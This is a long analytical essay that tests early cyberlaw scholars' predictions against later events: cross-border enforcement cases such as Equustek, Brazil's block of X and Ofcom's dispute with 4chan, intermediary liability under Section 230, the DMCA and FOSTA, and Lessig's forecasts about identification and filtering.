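Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor called Datalink of relabelling its products and stealing its trade secrets. Datalink left the province, ignored several court orders and went on selling online. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from the Canadian version of its search engine, but Datalink moved its goods to new pages, and most of its buyers were outside Canada. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld, by seven votes to two, an order that Google remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide. Google then persuaded a federal court in California that the order was unenforceable in the United States. When Google used that ruling to ask a British Columbia court to lift the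 order, the judge refused because nothing in American law forbade Google to comply.

The European Union's top court has been slightly more cautious. The French data protection regulator had fined Google for applying the "right to be forgotten", which lets people have certain links removed from searches for their name, only to searches made in Europe. In *Google v CNIL* (2019) the court held that EU law neither requires nor prohibits worldwide removal, so a national regulator may still order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information. Nine days later, in a case brought by the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek over insults on Facebook, the court ruled that EU law lets national courts order the worldwide removal of a post and others with equivalent content, within the limits of international law.

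These remain the leading rulings in Canada and the EU, but worldwide orders are still unusual. In 2024 Australia's online safety regulator tried to make X hide a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church from users worldwide, arguing that Australians could use a VPN to get round a local block. A judge refused to extend a temporary order, partly because other countries would probably ignore it, and the regulator dropped the case. Johnson and Post had expected evasion to make regulators give up, but here it led the regulator to seek a worldwide order.

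### Data held abroad

The EU's data protection law covers firms anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. As Goldsmith would have predicted, how well it can be enforced against a firm depends on where the firm keeps its assets. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, and both have their European headquarters in Dublin. Clearview AI, an American company that built a face recognition database from photographs on the web, has no office in the EU. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it a total of more than €90 million between 2022 and 2024, and Clearview said European law did not apply to it.

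States also use domestic firms to get data stored abroad. Goldsmith had described the offline version, in which an American grand jury ordered the local branch of a foreign bank to hand over records held in the Bahamas, possibly in breach of Bahamian law. In 2013, in a drugs case, a New York judge issued a warrant for e-mails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the 1986 statute behind the warrant did not cover data stored abroad. The case was before the Supreme Court when Congress settled the matter in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to produce data they control wherever they store it.

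The act also lets the American government make agreements under which foreign police can request data directly from American firms. The agreement with Britain took effect in 2022 and the one with Australia in 2024. The EU has adopted a similar regulation, which applies from August 2026 and lets prosecutors in one member state demand data from any provider serving the EU, wherever the data is stored. Goldsmith expected roughly this mixture of unilateral action and negotiated cooperation.

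### Brazil and X

Goldsmith remarked that CompuServe was free to close its German office, which would leave German threats largely empty. X tried this in Brazil in August 2024. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, had ordered it to suspend accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused, shut its Brazilian office and declined to name a legal representative.

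Moraes ordered access providers to block X for its more than 20 million Brazilian users and set a fine of 50,000 reais a day for anyone who used a VPN to reach it. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controls, and took money from them towards X's fines. Within weeks, X suspended the disputed X accounts, appointed a representative and paid 28.6 million reais, about $5 million. Moraes restored the service on 8 October.

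The United States imposed financial sanctions on Moraes in July 2025 and lifted them that December. The sanctions came too late to change the outcome for X, which had already gone back to operating under Brazilian orders.

### Britain and the foreign websites

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 applies to services with British users wherever their operators are. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces it, has estimated that the Act covers more than 100,000 services. Post worried about one country claiming authority over an enormous number of websites in this way.

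Ofcom has had little success collecting fines from them. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's director for online safety, told a House of Lords committee in October that Ofcom had issued 31 fines, worth more than £7 million, against 11 providers. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 percent of the amount fined. Some press accounts wrongly reported this as two of eleven fines paid. According to one such account, reproduced by Tsai (2026) in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, four of the sites had blocked British visitors and three were operating as before.

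The best-known site to refuse is 4chan, an American message board that Ofcom has fined £520,000 over age checks, its assessment of illegal content and its terms of service. In August 2025, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, asked a federal court in Washington to declare the British law unenforceable against them (Covington, *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability*, 2025). The judge dismissed the case in September 2026 because Ofcom, as part of a foreign state, is immune from such lawsuits (Curcio, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, 2026).

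Ofcom won the case but gained very little. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes the judge's observation that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer and not a neutral source, but he also quotes Ofcom's chief executive conceding that there may come a point when it cannot recover the money. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that Byrne answered Ofcom's renewed demand for payment with an AI-generated image of a hamster. 4chan, which told the court that it had no presence or operations abroad, is almost exactly the kind of defendant Goldsmith had in mind.

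Ofcom has the indirect tools that Goldsmith described. It can ask a court to cut off a site's income from Britain or to have the site blocked there. But Griffiths explained that it can do so only while a breach continues, so a site that blocks British visitors is safe from such an order even if it never pays its fine. *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock* (Bennett, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Ofcom said it could take no further legal action against a forum that promotes suicide, because the forum had blocked most British users. People in Britain could still reach it with a VPN. Griffiths has suggested that Parliament let Ofcom seek orders in advance, and for non-payment alone.

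Large companies behave differently. Ofcom (2026) announced in October that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles complaints about hate and terror content. Meta is challenging fines based on worldwide revenue, according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*, but it is arguing about their size before a British court. Griffiths noted that the biggest firms typically have British assets, which bailiffs can seize.

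The American response has become political. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) describes a perception among American politicians that British and European safety laws overreach. Two bills in Congress would remove foreign regulators' immunity so that Americans could sue them. In a short blog post, *1996*, Muffett quotes the passage in which Johnson and Post imagined Singapore or Iraq regulating American companies, and calls many of their article's main insights "bang on the money, even today". That judgement is fair for their predictions about the claims governments would make.

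### What neither side foresaw

Goldsmith came close to seeing the problem. He wrote that a country's rules would indirectly affect people abroad who depended on a service provider with a presence in that country, but he did not expect many people to be so dependent. If CompuServe's customers in other countries disliked the effects of German law, he wrote, they could choose among dozens of other access services.

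If someone in Ohio with no assets in Austria insults an Austrian politician on Facebook, no American court would make her pay an Austrian judgment. Goldsmith's account is right that she is legally safe. But Facebook has its European headquarters in Dublin and billions in European revenue, so an Austrian court can order it to remove the post, possibly worldwide. She isn't a party to the case and may never hear of it. She could post on another site, but few of the people she wants to reach would be there.

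Post also failed to predict this. He worried that the owner of a website would face dozens of legal systems at once. Small website owners mostly escaped that because foreign governments couldn't reach them or didn't try. The companies that do answer to dozens of governments are the largest ones, which can afford the lawyers, and they apply the resulting restrictions to their users. Both men pictured a speaker with her own site, but by the 2010s most people spoke through a handful of companies with business at stake in nearly every large country.

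Location technology limits how much one country's law affects users elsewhere. If X hides a post only in Brazil, readers in Ohio can still see it. Users elsewhere are affected when a court orders worldwide removal, or when a company adopts one rule for everyone because it is simpler, as Yahoo! did with its ban on hate items. Nobody outside the companies knows how often they adopt such rules, but this probably matters more than the court orders.

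### The four questions

| | Goldsmith | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Right. Conflicts between national laws multiplied, and states went on regulating. | Partly right. Overlapping claims became common, but few websites have to obey them all. |
| Mechanism | Partly right. States worked through local firms, but he underrated how far users would depend on those firms. | Partly right. Cheap worldwide reach did cause the conflicts, but the burden fell on a few large companies. |
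| Timing | Right. He expected rapid progress in controlling who sees what, and firms were selling location tools within five years. | Undecided. He gave no dates. |
| Remedy | Partly right. | Undecided. He asked lawyers to rethink settled principles and proposed no replacement. |

Goldsmith proposed applying existing law to local effects and letting arbitration handle what people could settle by contract. Existing law has worked against companies with local assets but poorly against sites like 4chan. Arbitration has worked for domain names. It has done much less for ordinary purchases, and the EU closed its online platform for consumer disputes in July 2025 because so few people used it. Goldsmith had warned that most online transactions would be worth too little for anyone to bother with a dispute.

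## Predictions about liability for what users post

Goldsmith expected governments to control online activity through the firms within their reach. Other scholars asked how that pressure, in the form of intermediary liability (a firm's legal responsibility for what its users post or do), would affect users and the people they harm. They predicted that firms would remove too much if they became liable as soon as someone complained. They also predicted that if firms were never liable, people injured by a post would often have nobody to sue.

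### Why it became risky to moderate

American libel law has long distinguished publishers from distributors. A newspaper is liable for the libel it prints because its editors choose what to publish. A bookshop or library is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a work was defamatory. Online services did not fit either category well.

In 1991 a federal court in New York had to classify CompuServe, which carried an electronic newsletter accused of defaming a rival. The judge in *Cubby v. CompuServe* compared the company to a library and dismissed the claim against it, since it had no reason to know what the newsletter contained. Four years later a state judge reached the opposite result in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. A user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" board had accused Stratton Oakmont, an investment bank, of fraud over a share offering. Prodigy sold itself as a family service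 and deleted offensive messages, so the judge treated it as a publisher. (The bank's founder later went to prison for securities fraud.)

Together the rulings rewarded services for not reviewing what users posted. Zittrain (2006) writes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping* that the rulings also rested on a mistake, because CompuServe did hold uploaded files in a preview area for its staff and contractors to check.

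Goldman's *Electronic Networks and Computer Bulletin Boards* (1994) cites three articles from 1992 and 1993 which warned that operators would run their boards "blindly" to avoid liability. David Johnson, who later co-wrote "Law and Borders", was one of the writers. Goldman disagreed. He thought a sliding scale, on which more control brings more liability, could produce "wholly satisfactory results" because each operator could choose its own mix of control and liability. The Prodigy ruling in 1995 bore out the three articles' warning.

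### Two forecasts from the early 1990s

Henry Perritt, a law professor at Villanova University, gave the fullest early account. In *Tort Liability, the First Amendment, and Equal Access to Electronic Networks* (1992), he predicted that networks liable for what users post would "be quick to cut off anyone whose activities might give rise to liability". He thought this could be worse than official censorship in one respect, because a government agency that silences someone must respect the First Amendment and give a fair hearing, while a private network can usually rely on its contract.

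Perritt also wanted anyone who was injured by online content and could prove fault to be able to get compensation from someone who could afford to pay. As a compromise, he proposed that a complaint should count only if it came with enough evidence to show a real legal harm. A court could then declare whether the message was unlawful, and a network could sometimes escape liability by identifying the user. He advised against a comprehensive statute and wanted courts to work out the rules case by case.

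Goldman, who then published as Eric Schlachter, warned that if the law blamed system operators too much, they would leave the industry, and if it blamed them too little, there would be "numerous situations where injured parties are left without recourse". He had some evidence for the first danger. In 1984 police in Los Angeles arrested Thomas Tcimpidis, who ran a bulletin board from which a user had distributed stolen telephone card numbers. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, but Goldman wrote that some operators had closed their boards after the arrest (Schlachter, in *System Operator Liability*).

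Others shared the worry. Elkin-Koren (1995), in *Copyright Law and Social Dialogue on the Information Superhighway*, argued against holding bulletin board operators liable for copyright infringement. Zittrain (1997), in *The Rise and Fall of Sysopdom*, wrote that fear of the legal system was "threatening to drive the amateur sysop to extinction". Sysops, or system operators, were the mostly unpaid people who ran discussion forums. They did not die out, and tens of thousands of volunteers now moderate forums on Reddit alone. This may be because of a change in the law: Congress had already protected moderators when Zittrain wrote, but courts were only beginning to establish how far the protection went.

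### Congress chose two different rules

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act became law in February 1996. Under it, no provider or user of an online service can be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It also protects firms that remove material in good faith. Congress wanted to reverse the Prodigy ruling so that services could moderate without taking on a publisher's liability. The text left open whether a service could still be liable as a distributor once it knew about a harmful post.

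Days after the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts with jokes about the dead and told readers to call Kenneth Zeran's number in Seattle. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements, received death threats, and new messages appeared as AOL deleted the old ones. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL from liability even after Zeran had complained. The judges reasoned that providers would otherwise have to investigate every complaint quickly and make a legal judgment, and that they would simply delete messages, since they could be liable only for leaving them up. The court thus relied partly on the effect Perritt had forecast, but the immunity it recognized was much broader than he had recommended.

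Congress wrote a different rule for copyright in 1998, in Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. A host is not liable if it promptly removes material after a copyright owner complains. The user can send a counter-notice to have the material restored, and anyone who knowingly misrepresents a claim can owe damages. Access providers, which only carry data, have broader protection, but they must have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. In 2006 Zittrain described that condition as largely untested.

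After 1998, the same American companies had near-total immunity for libel but were subject to a notice rule for copyright. This allows a test of both forecasts in one country, though an imperfect one, because copyright owners are better organised than victims of libel.

### Removal on notice

Early evidence showed that internet providers often complied with baseless copyright notices. *Censorship by Proxy* (Kreimer 2006) describes an experiment in which a researcher sent baseless copyright complaints to ten Dutch providers, and seven promptly complied. In 2003 the voting machine maker Diebold used copyright notices to suppress leaked e-mails about flaws in its products. Of the dozens of providers it wrote to, only one is known to have resisted. Diebold eventually paid $125,000 for misrepresenting its claims, but few other senders have had to pay.

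The most extreme case involved a Pennsylvania law against child pornography. The state asked access providers to block about 400 web addresses, and they also blocked around 1.2 million innocent websites because it was easier to block a group of sites than one page. A provider insisted on a court order only once, and the state's attorney general responded with a press release that in effect accused it of aiding paedophiles. Kreimer was one of the lawyers who challenged the law, but his figures come from the court's findings.

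His explanation was that a provider earns very little from any one customer, so it is "almost always cheaper to drop a marginal website than to employ counsel". In *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (2002), Hamdani had similarly argued that a provider liable for everything its users do bears the full cost of a harmful post but gets only part of the benefit of a harmless one.

Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, thought these fears were exaggerated. Their main subject was computer viruses, but they also argued that the Zeran ruling was wrong. They wrote that no court would hold a bookshop liable because a random customer told the cashier a book was libellous. In their view, the law would require only reasonable precautions, and a provider that removed too much would lose customers. Kreimer replied that students, employees and library users don't choose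 their provider, and that people who change provider may lose their e-mail address. Customers also can't punish removals they never hear about.

Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter tested the forecast on a larger scale in *Efficient Process or "Chilling Effects"?* (2006), which examined 876 copyright notices from a public archive, most of them supplied by Google. About 30 percent raised an obvious question for a court, such as whether the use was fair or whether copyright covered the material. More than half of the notices asking Google to remove search links came from businesses complaining about apparent competitors. The sample was skewed because it contained only notices that recipients had chosen to share.

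*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), a much larger study by Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined a random sample of about 1,800 takedown requests from more than 108 million that the same archive had received over six months in 2013. In 4.2 percent, the targeted material plainly did not match the copyrighted work, which would mean about 4.5 million mistaken requests in the full set. About 28 percent had features that cast doubt on their validity. The researchers also interviewed companies and found that some removed material they thought lawful because they feared losing legal protection. Users rarely sent counter-notices, partly because doing so could invite a lawsuit.

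Both studies show that the statute's formal requirements fail to screen out many weak complaints. They don't prove that 30 percent of removals were wrong, because a questionable notice may still be valid and some recipients reject bad ones. Still, the findings count against Lichtman and Posner's view that requiring a detailed showing, as copyright law does, would prevent liability on a mere accusation. Seltzer (2010), in *Free Speech Unmoored in Copyright's Safe Harbor*, called the system a "prior restraint by proxy", meaning that private firms block speech before any court has judged it.

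None of the early writers anticipated how many copyright complaints companies would receive. In 2005 Google received a little over 30 a month. By 2013 copyright owners were using software to send them by the million, and Google was using software to process them. In proposing his safeguards, Perritt assumed that a person would read each complaint. Large firms also went beyond what the statute required, most famously with YouTube's Content ID, which checks uploads automatically.

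Some evidence suggests that notice rules need not lead firms to remove everything reported to them. In 2017 Germany passed a law that threatened large social networks with fines of up to €50 million if they systematically failed to remove illegal posts. Critics expected mass deletion. In the first half of 2018 YouTube removed 27 percent of the items reported under the law, and Twitter removed 11 percent. The companies' own figures don't show whether the removals were correct, but a firm acting only out of fear would have removed far more. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) dispute that liability inevitably chills speech. They argue that automated monitoring has made prevention more feasible, and that platforms can have a financial interest in tolerating bad actors.

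Both sides are partly right because they had different firms in mind. Kreimer's account fits a small host, for which hiring a lawyer costs more than losing a customer, better than it fits a company with thousands of reviewers and a large legal department.

### People with nobody to sue

Zeran never found out who had posted the advertisements, and he blamed AOL for keeping inadequate records. His experience was close to what Goldman had described, and it became common for the wrongdoer to be unknown and the company immune from liability.

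*Doe v. GTE Corporation* (2003) shows that finding the wrongdoer may not help the victim. People had secretly filmed college athletes undressing in locker rooms and sold the videos online. The athletes won a judgment of more than $500 million against the sellers but had little prospect of collecting it. They also sued the companies that hosted the websites, and lost. Judge Frank Easterbrook's opinion suggested that Section 230 might not be as broad as other courts thought, but found that the hosts owed the athletes no duty under ordinary law either. The athletes would probably have lost even without Section 230, which weakens the argument against the statute in this instance.

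David Ardia tried to measure the wider effect of Section 230 in *Free Speech Savior or Shield for Scoundrels* (2010). He read 184 court decisions on the law and found that more than a third of the claims survived the defence, so the immunity was less absolute than its critics suggested. But claims that survived could still fail later, and the decisions leave out people whose lawyers advised them not to sue.

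Tushnet (2008), in *Power Without Responsibility*, saw that the two forecasts could come true together. She argued that American rules favoured access providers over both speakers and people harmed by speech. A provider could silence a user without having to explain why, and leave up defamatory posts without being held liable. Perritt had raised a similar worry about silenced users. A decade after Tushnet, a column in Communications of the ACM said legal opinion on Section 230 had moved "from comfort to concern", while the copyright compromise had proved surprisingly durable.

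Immunity did not always leave a problem unsolved, though. Lichtman and Posner wanted providers to be liable for viruses that spread through their networks because they believed immunity would give providers too little reason to act. A working paper announced on the Technology Liberation Front blog (2012) argued in response that providers had developed informal institutions that set security rules and punished networks that broke them. Reputation mattered in these institutions because providers need one another's cooperation, but they do not need the cooperation of someone like Zeran.

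### The sex-trafficking exception

Congress narrowed Section 230 in April 2018 with a law usually called FOSTA. The law made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, and removed immunity from some claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. As *You Can't Say That on the Internet* (2021) points out, it did nothing about the traffickers, whose conduct was already illegal.

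Some sites reacted to FOSTA before the president had signed it. Craigslist closed its personals section in the United States within two days of the Senate vote, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit closed several forums. Most of what Craigslist removed was lawful, but it gave up the whole section because separating the lawful advertisements from the unlawful ones would have been costly and uncertain, a calculation Perritt and Kreimer had described.

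There was less evidence that the law helped victims. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted at least 11 prosecutions from 2014 to 2020 of people who ran commercial sex platforms. Prosecutors had used the new crime in only one of them, largely because older laws worked well enough. As of March 2021 no victim had received damages under the new provisions. The office also reported that the market had split up and that many platforms had moved abroad, which made evidence harder to obtain.

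The effects of FOSTA are difficult to separate from those of the FBI's seizure of Backpage, the largest site for such advertisements, five days before the law took effect. In a survey by the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling (2020), about 72 percent of 98 respondents recruited online blamed the two events for greater economic instability, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The group opposed the law, and its respondents were not a random sample, so the percentages probably don't apply to sex workers generally.

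FOSTA shows only how sites respond to a rather blunt exception to immunity, with criminal penalties and vague terms. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the law, but only after reading its criminal provision narrowly, as a ban on aiding or abetting prostitution. Lichtman and Posner had proposed a duty to take reasonable care, which Congress has not tried. Still, the sites' first reactions count against the view that the fear of over-removal was exaggerated.

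### The disputes of the 2020s

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub argued that social media companies had aided Islamic State by letting it use their services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group only the services they offered everyone. Kreimer had discussed how anti-terrorism laws might be used against intermediaries. His example was Sami Al-Hussayen, a student in Idaho whom prosecutors charged with supporting terrorism by running a website for an Islamic charity. A jury acquitted him of those charges.

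In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed a $1 billion copyright verdict that record companies had won against Cox, an internet access provider, after it failed to cut off subscribers whom they had repeatedly accused of piracy. Cutting off such subscribers was the safe-harbour condition that Zittrain had called untested. According to Truth on the Market's *Decorative Safe Harbors*, a provider of ordinary internet access is not liable merely because some subscribers use it for piracy. The article argues that the ruling may make the 1998 protections largely irrelevant, since a firm has little reason to meet the conditions of a safe harbour if it would not be liable anyway.

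In 1992 Perritt came close to two newer arguments. He asked whether the law should force networks to carry everyone, and warned that such a duty would raise First Amendment problems for a network that selects its material. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could remove or rank posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts, but a majority said that the First Amendment protects compiling and arranging other people's posts in a feed as expression.

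Perritt also argued that a firm that organises content, for instance with indexes and other "pointers", should have First Amendment protection but should also be liable for negligence. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had recommended. A federal appeals court reasoned from *Moody* that if a feed is the platform's own expression, Section 230 does not protect it, because the section covers only other people's information. Another appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, in a case about the 2015 church shooting in Charleston. Perritt was thinking of bibliographies rather than personalised feeds, but he had identified the trade-off between speech protection and immunity from liability that now divides the courts.

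Early scholarship did not predict the trials over addictive design well. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said their products had addicted her as a child. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. Families, school districts and state governments have brought thousands of similar claims. To avoid Section 230, the plaintiff in Los Angeles based her case on features the companies had built themselves, such as endless scrolling. Scholars from Perritt to Kreimer had assumed that the wrongdoer was a user and asked whether the firm should be liable for what the user did. In *Making Technology Visible* (2006), Elkin-Koren did point out that liability rules influence how firms design technology, but she was writing about copyright.

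In December 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill's enactment. The section was still in force on its thirtieth anniversary a few weeks later, as CircleID's *Thirty Years of Original Sin of Digital and AI Governance* complained. Congress has found it easier to add notice rules for particular harms. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. It has no counter-notice procedure or penalty for false requests, so it offers less protection against mistakes than the copyright law does.

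The European Union has come closest to Perritt's proposal. Since 2000, its law has protected hosts from liability for illegal content only until they know about it. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps that rule and adds procedures. Complaints must include reasons and the exact location of the material. Platforms must explain removals to the affected users, let them appeal, and suspend people who frequently send plainly unfounded complaints. Services with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess the risks their systems create, and can be fined up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading account badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, so it is little evidence of whether the notice rules work.

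### The four questions

Both problems arose. Studies of copyright notices found that hosts receive many doubtful complaints and sometimes remove lawful material rather than contest them, and hosts reacted similarly to FOSTA. Section 230 left people like Zeran without compensation. Goldman deserves particular credit for predicting both problems in 1994, when a reader of *Cubby* alone might have thought that ordinary libel law was adequate. Kreimer's article is less impressive as a forecast because by 2006 he was mostly describing what had already happened.

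Scholars correctly predicted that smaller firms would remove material because a dispute would cost more than a user was worth. This explanation was only partly right for the largest firms, where automated systems made most of the decisions and staff sometimes refused requests. Lichtman and Posner were wrong to expect customers to prevent much of the excessive removal. Nobody connected liability with the design features now at issue in the addiction trials.

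Perritt and Goldman gave no dates, so their timing is undecided, though both problems were visible within about ten years of their articles.

The remedy is also undecided. Perritt and Goldman both wanted firms to act on well-founded complaints, and Perritt also wanted safeguards for the accused. American copyright law adopted part of that idea, but its safeguards have been weak in practice. The Digital Services Act adopts more of it, but no study comparable to the 2016 one has yet measured how many lawful posts Europeans lose under the Act.

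## The prediction that the internet would come to demand identification

Perritt and Goldman mostly took the design of the network as given and asked who should pay for the harm people did on it. Lawrence Lessig expected the design to change. He thought online businesses would build tools to identify their customers, and that these tools would let governments regulate nearly everyone. He made this argument in a 1998 talk and, a year later, in what is probably the best-known book in cyberlaw.

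### Four regulators

*The Laws of Cyberspace* (Lessig, 1998) begins with the four constraints on behavior that Lessig later used to argue against Easterbrook. Law works through the threat of punishment, social norms through other people's disapproval, and markets through price. Architecture makes some things physically difficult or impossible. For example, a library without a ramp keeps out someone in a wheelchair, whatever the law says about access. Online, code constrains behavior as architecture does.

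Lessig's main example was children's access to pornography. In an American town, the law forbids selling it to them, most shopkeepers would refuse anyway, and children have little money. But the law and the norms work only because children can't easily hide their age. On the internet of 1995, hiding it took no effort, so the same laws and norms achieved much less.

Lessig called this a difference in regulability, or how easily a government can regulate conduct in a place. Regulability depends on knowing who is acting, where they are and what they are doing. The internet's basic protocols required none of this information, and Lessig (2000) pointed out in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* that the protocols therefore protected free speech much as the First Amendment does.

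People had chosen a design for the internet that did not identify users, and they could choose another. At the University of Chicago, anyone could plug a computer into a socket and go online anonymously, because the provost, a free speech scholar, had decided they should be able to. At Harvard, users had to register their machines, and the university could trace what each machine did. Both networks ran the same protocols, but Harvard had added a layer of control on top.

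Governments could do the same thing on a larger scale. They could constrain people by making companies change the code rather than by punishing people. Lessig thought the American Constitution offered little protection against this, because it does little to stop the government from regulating business. In November 1997 the FBI had proposed that every encryption product include a way for the authorities to read the messages.

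Lessig credited Joel Reidenberg, a law professor, and two others with publishing similar points before him. Andrew Shapiro's *The Disappearance of Cyberspace and the Rise of Code* (1998) also described cyberspace as a "locus of control" and not a separate place, but Lessig counted Shapiro among the students who had influenced his own book, so the two don't count as independent forecasters.

### From shopping to passports

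Lessig based his prediction on stories that two science-fiction writers told at a conference in 1996. Vernor Vinge described a world full of networked chips, with part of each one reserved for the government. Tom Maddox added that business would help, because it also does better in a well-regulated world. In the preface to *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lessig combined these and predicted that commerce would write the controls "with the backing of the government".

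The argument runs in five steps:

1. Online sellers worry about fraud and want to know whom they are dealing with.
2. They start asking for digital certificates. A certificate is a small file in which a trusted body vouches for a fact about the holder, such as a name, a country or simply being over 18. Encryption stops anyone from forging it, and the browser can present it automatically.
3. As more sites ask, going without a certificate becomes a nuisance, and most people get one.
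4. Governments order sites to check certificates and to apply the law that fits the visitor's age or home country. They don't have to find or punish any user.
5. Because the United States is the largest market, its standards spread, and every other government gains the same power, however repressive it is.

The third step matters most, because Lessig knew that experts would always find a way round the controls. He wrote that "tiny controls, consistently enforced, are enough to direct very large animals", and called this the principle of bovinity.

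In the 1998 talk, Lessig compared certificates to the internal passports of Tsarist Russia, which the Bolsheviks abolished and Stalin brought back. He admitted that the comparison was a bit of a cheat, since Americans already carry driving licences that work as passports. Licences stay fairly harmless because checking them all the time would cost too much. He wrote that "inefficiency in real space technologies of control" produces liberty. Online, a check costs almost nothing and the user may not notice it. This point has held up much better than his prediction about certificates.

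### Zones and filters

Lessig's claims about speech concerned two ways of keeping children away from pornography. In zoning, the site checks the visitor's age and turns children away. In filtering, someone labels the content, and software nearer the reader uses the labels to decide what to block.

Lessig forecast in *Reading the Constitution in Cyberspace* (1996) that the internet would become extremely well zoned. The next year, the Supreme Court considered online zoning in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, which struck down the federal ban on indecency online. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor cited Lessig's article repeatedly in a separate opinion, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist. She reasoned that a state may create "adult zones" as long as adults can still get in. Such zones work offline because of geography and identity, since a club has a door and the person at the door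 can see who is a child, but visitors to a website could hide their age.

But O'Connor also wrote that cyberspace "is malleable". Some sites already had gateways that asked for a credit card or an adult identification number, which she compared to a bouncer checking a licence. Since many sites and chat rooms couldn't yet use them, she agreed that the ban on displaying indecent material was unconstitutional, at least until such gateways were available everywhere. Because her vote depended on the technology of 1997, legislators could read it as an invitation to try again later.

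In Taipei, Lessig complained that the Court had treated the internet's current design as the only possible one, which is a fair criticism of the majority but not of O'Connor.

Lessig had a harsher view of filters. Many opponents of the indecency law preferred PICS, the labelling standard that Goldsmith also had hopes for, because it seemed to leave the choice to parents. Lessig argued in *Wired* in 1997 that PICS could be worse than the statute. Filters using its labels could block any kind of content, and they could operate at any level, from a parent's computer to an employer, an access provider or a national border. Readers might never learn that anything was missing, whereas a statute is public and people can challenge it in court.

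PICS failed because few sites labelled themselves. Filters instead used lists compiled by private companies. Since 2013 the largest British access providers have steered new customers towards a household filter, and in 2014 the Open Rights Group, a campaign group, found that at least one provider's filter blocked almost one in five of 100,000 popular websites. Lessig was right about who would run the filters and how much they would block, but wrong about the labels.

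In 1998 the US Congress passed a narrower law on commercial pornography, the Child Online Protection Act, which accepted a digital certificate as proof of age. The Supreme Court kept it from taking effect in 2004, partly because filters on home computers might protect children just as well with less burden on adults.

### The verdicts of 2006 and 2009

Ordinary people never got digital certificates. The closest equivalent was Microsoft's Passport, a single login for many websites, but companies such as eBay were dropping it by 2005.

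Lessig (2006) kept his identity prediction in the revised *Code version 2.0*, though he reported that friends called it a "whopper". He conceded that some of the book's predictions had not come true "yet" and that he wasn't sure what time horizon he'd had in mind, but he said he was more confident than in 1999. He joked that he might be hedging his bets, since being wrong would mean a freer internet.

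Cato Unbound, an online magazine published by the libertarian Cato Institute, invited critics to judge the book on its tenth anniversary. The first to respond was Declan McCullagh, a journalist whom Lessig had attacked by name in the last chapter, with *What Larry Didn't Get* (2009). He agreed that design choices matter and credited Lessig with foreseeing the FBI's tracking of mobile phones. But he noted that Passport "died an unlamented death", and he thought Congress's record since 1999 made it a poor guardian of online freedom.

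Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst, was blunter in Cato Unbound's *Code, Pessimism, and the Illusion of "Perfect Control"*. He wrote that "anonymity remains the online norm". His evidence was that governments and companies were still struggling with spam, harassment and piracy, which would be easier to stop if they knew who was responsible. He added that AOL, the closed online service Lessig had worried about, had been forced to open up.

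Tim Lee's *Sizing Up "Code" with 20/20 Hindsight*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, was the most useful critique because it tested the mechanism behind Lessig's prediction. Lessig had assumed that online shopping would need strong proof of identity. Lee pointed out that businesses had found lighter checks good enough for most sales, and that customers didn't want to hand their identities to Microsoft.

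In *Continuing the Work of Code*, published in Cato Unbound, Lessig replied to McCullagh and Thierer that he had been wrong about certificates but right that the internet had become far easier to regulate. By then cookies could track people from site to site, network operators could inspect the contents of passing traffic, and sites could estimate a visitor's location. Companies had built these tools for their own purposes, and governments had begun to use them.

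His prediction was well supported for location, as the Yahoo! case had already shown. The commercial mechanism worked there as he had described, except that it revealed people's countries and not their names or ages.

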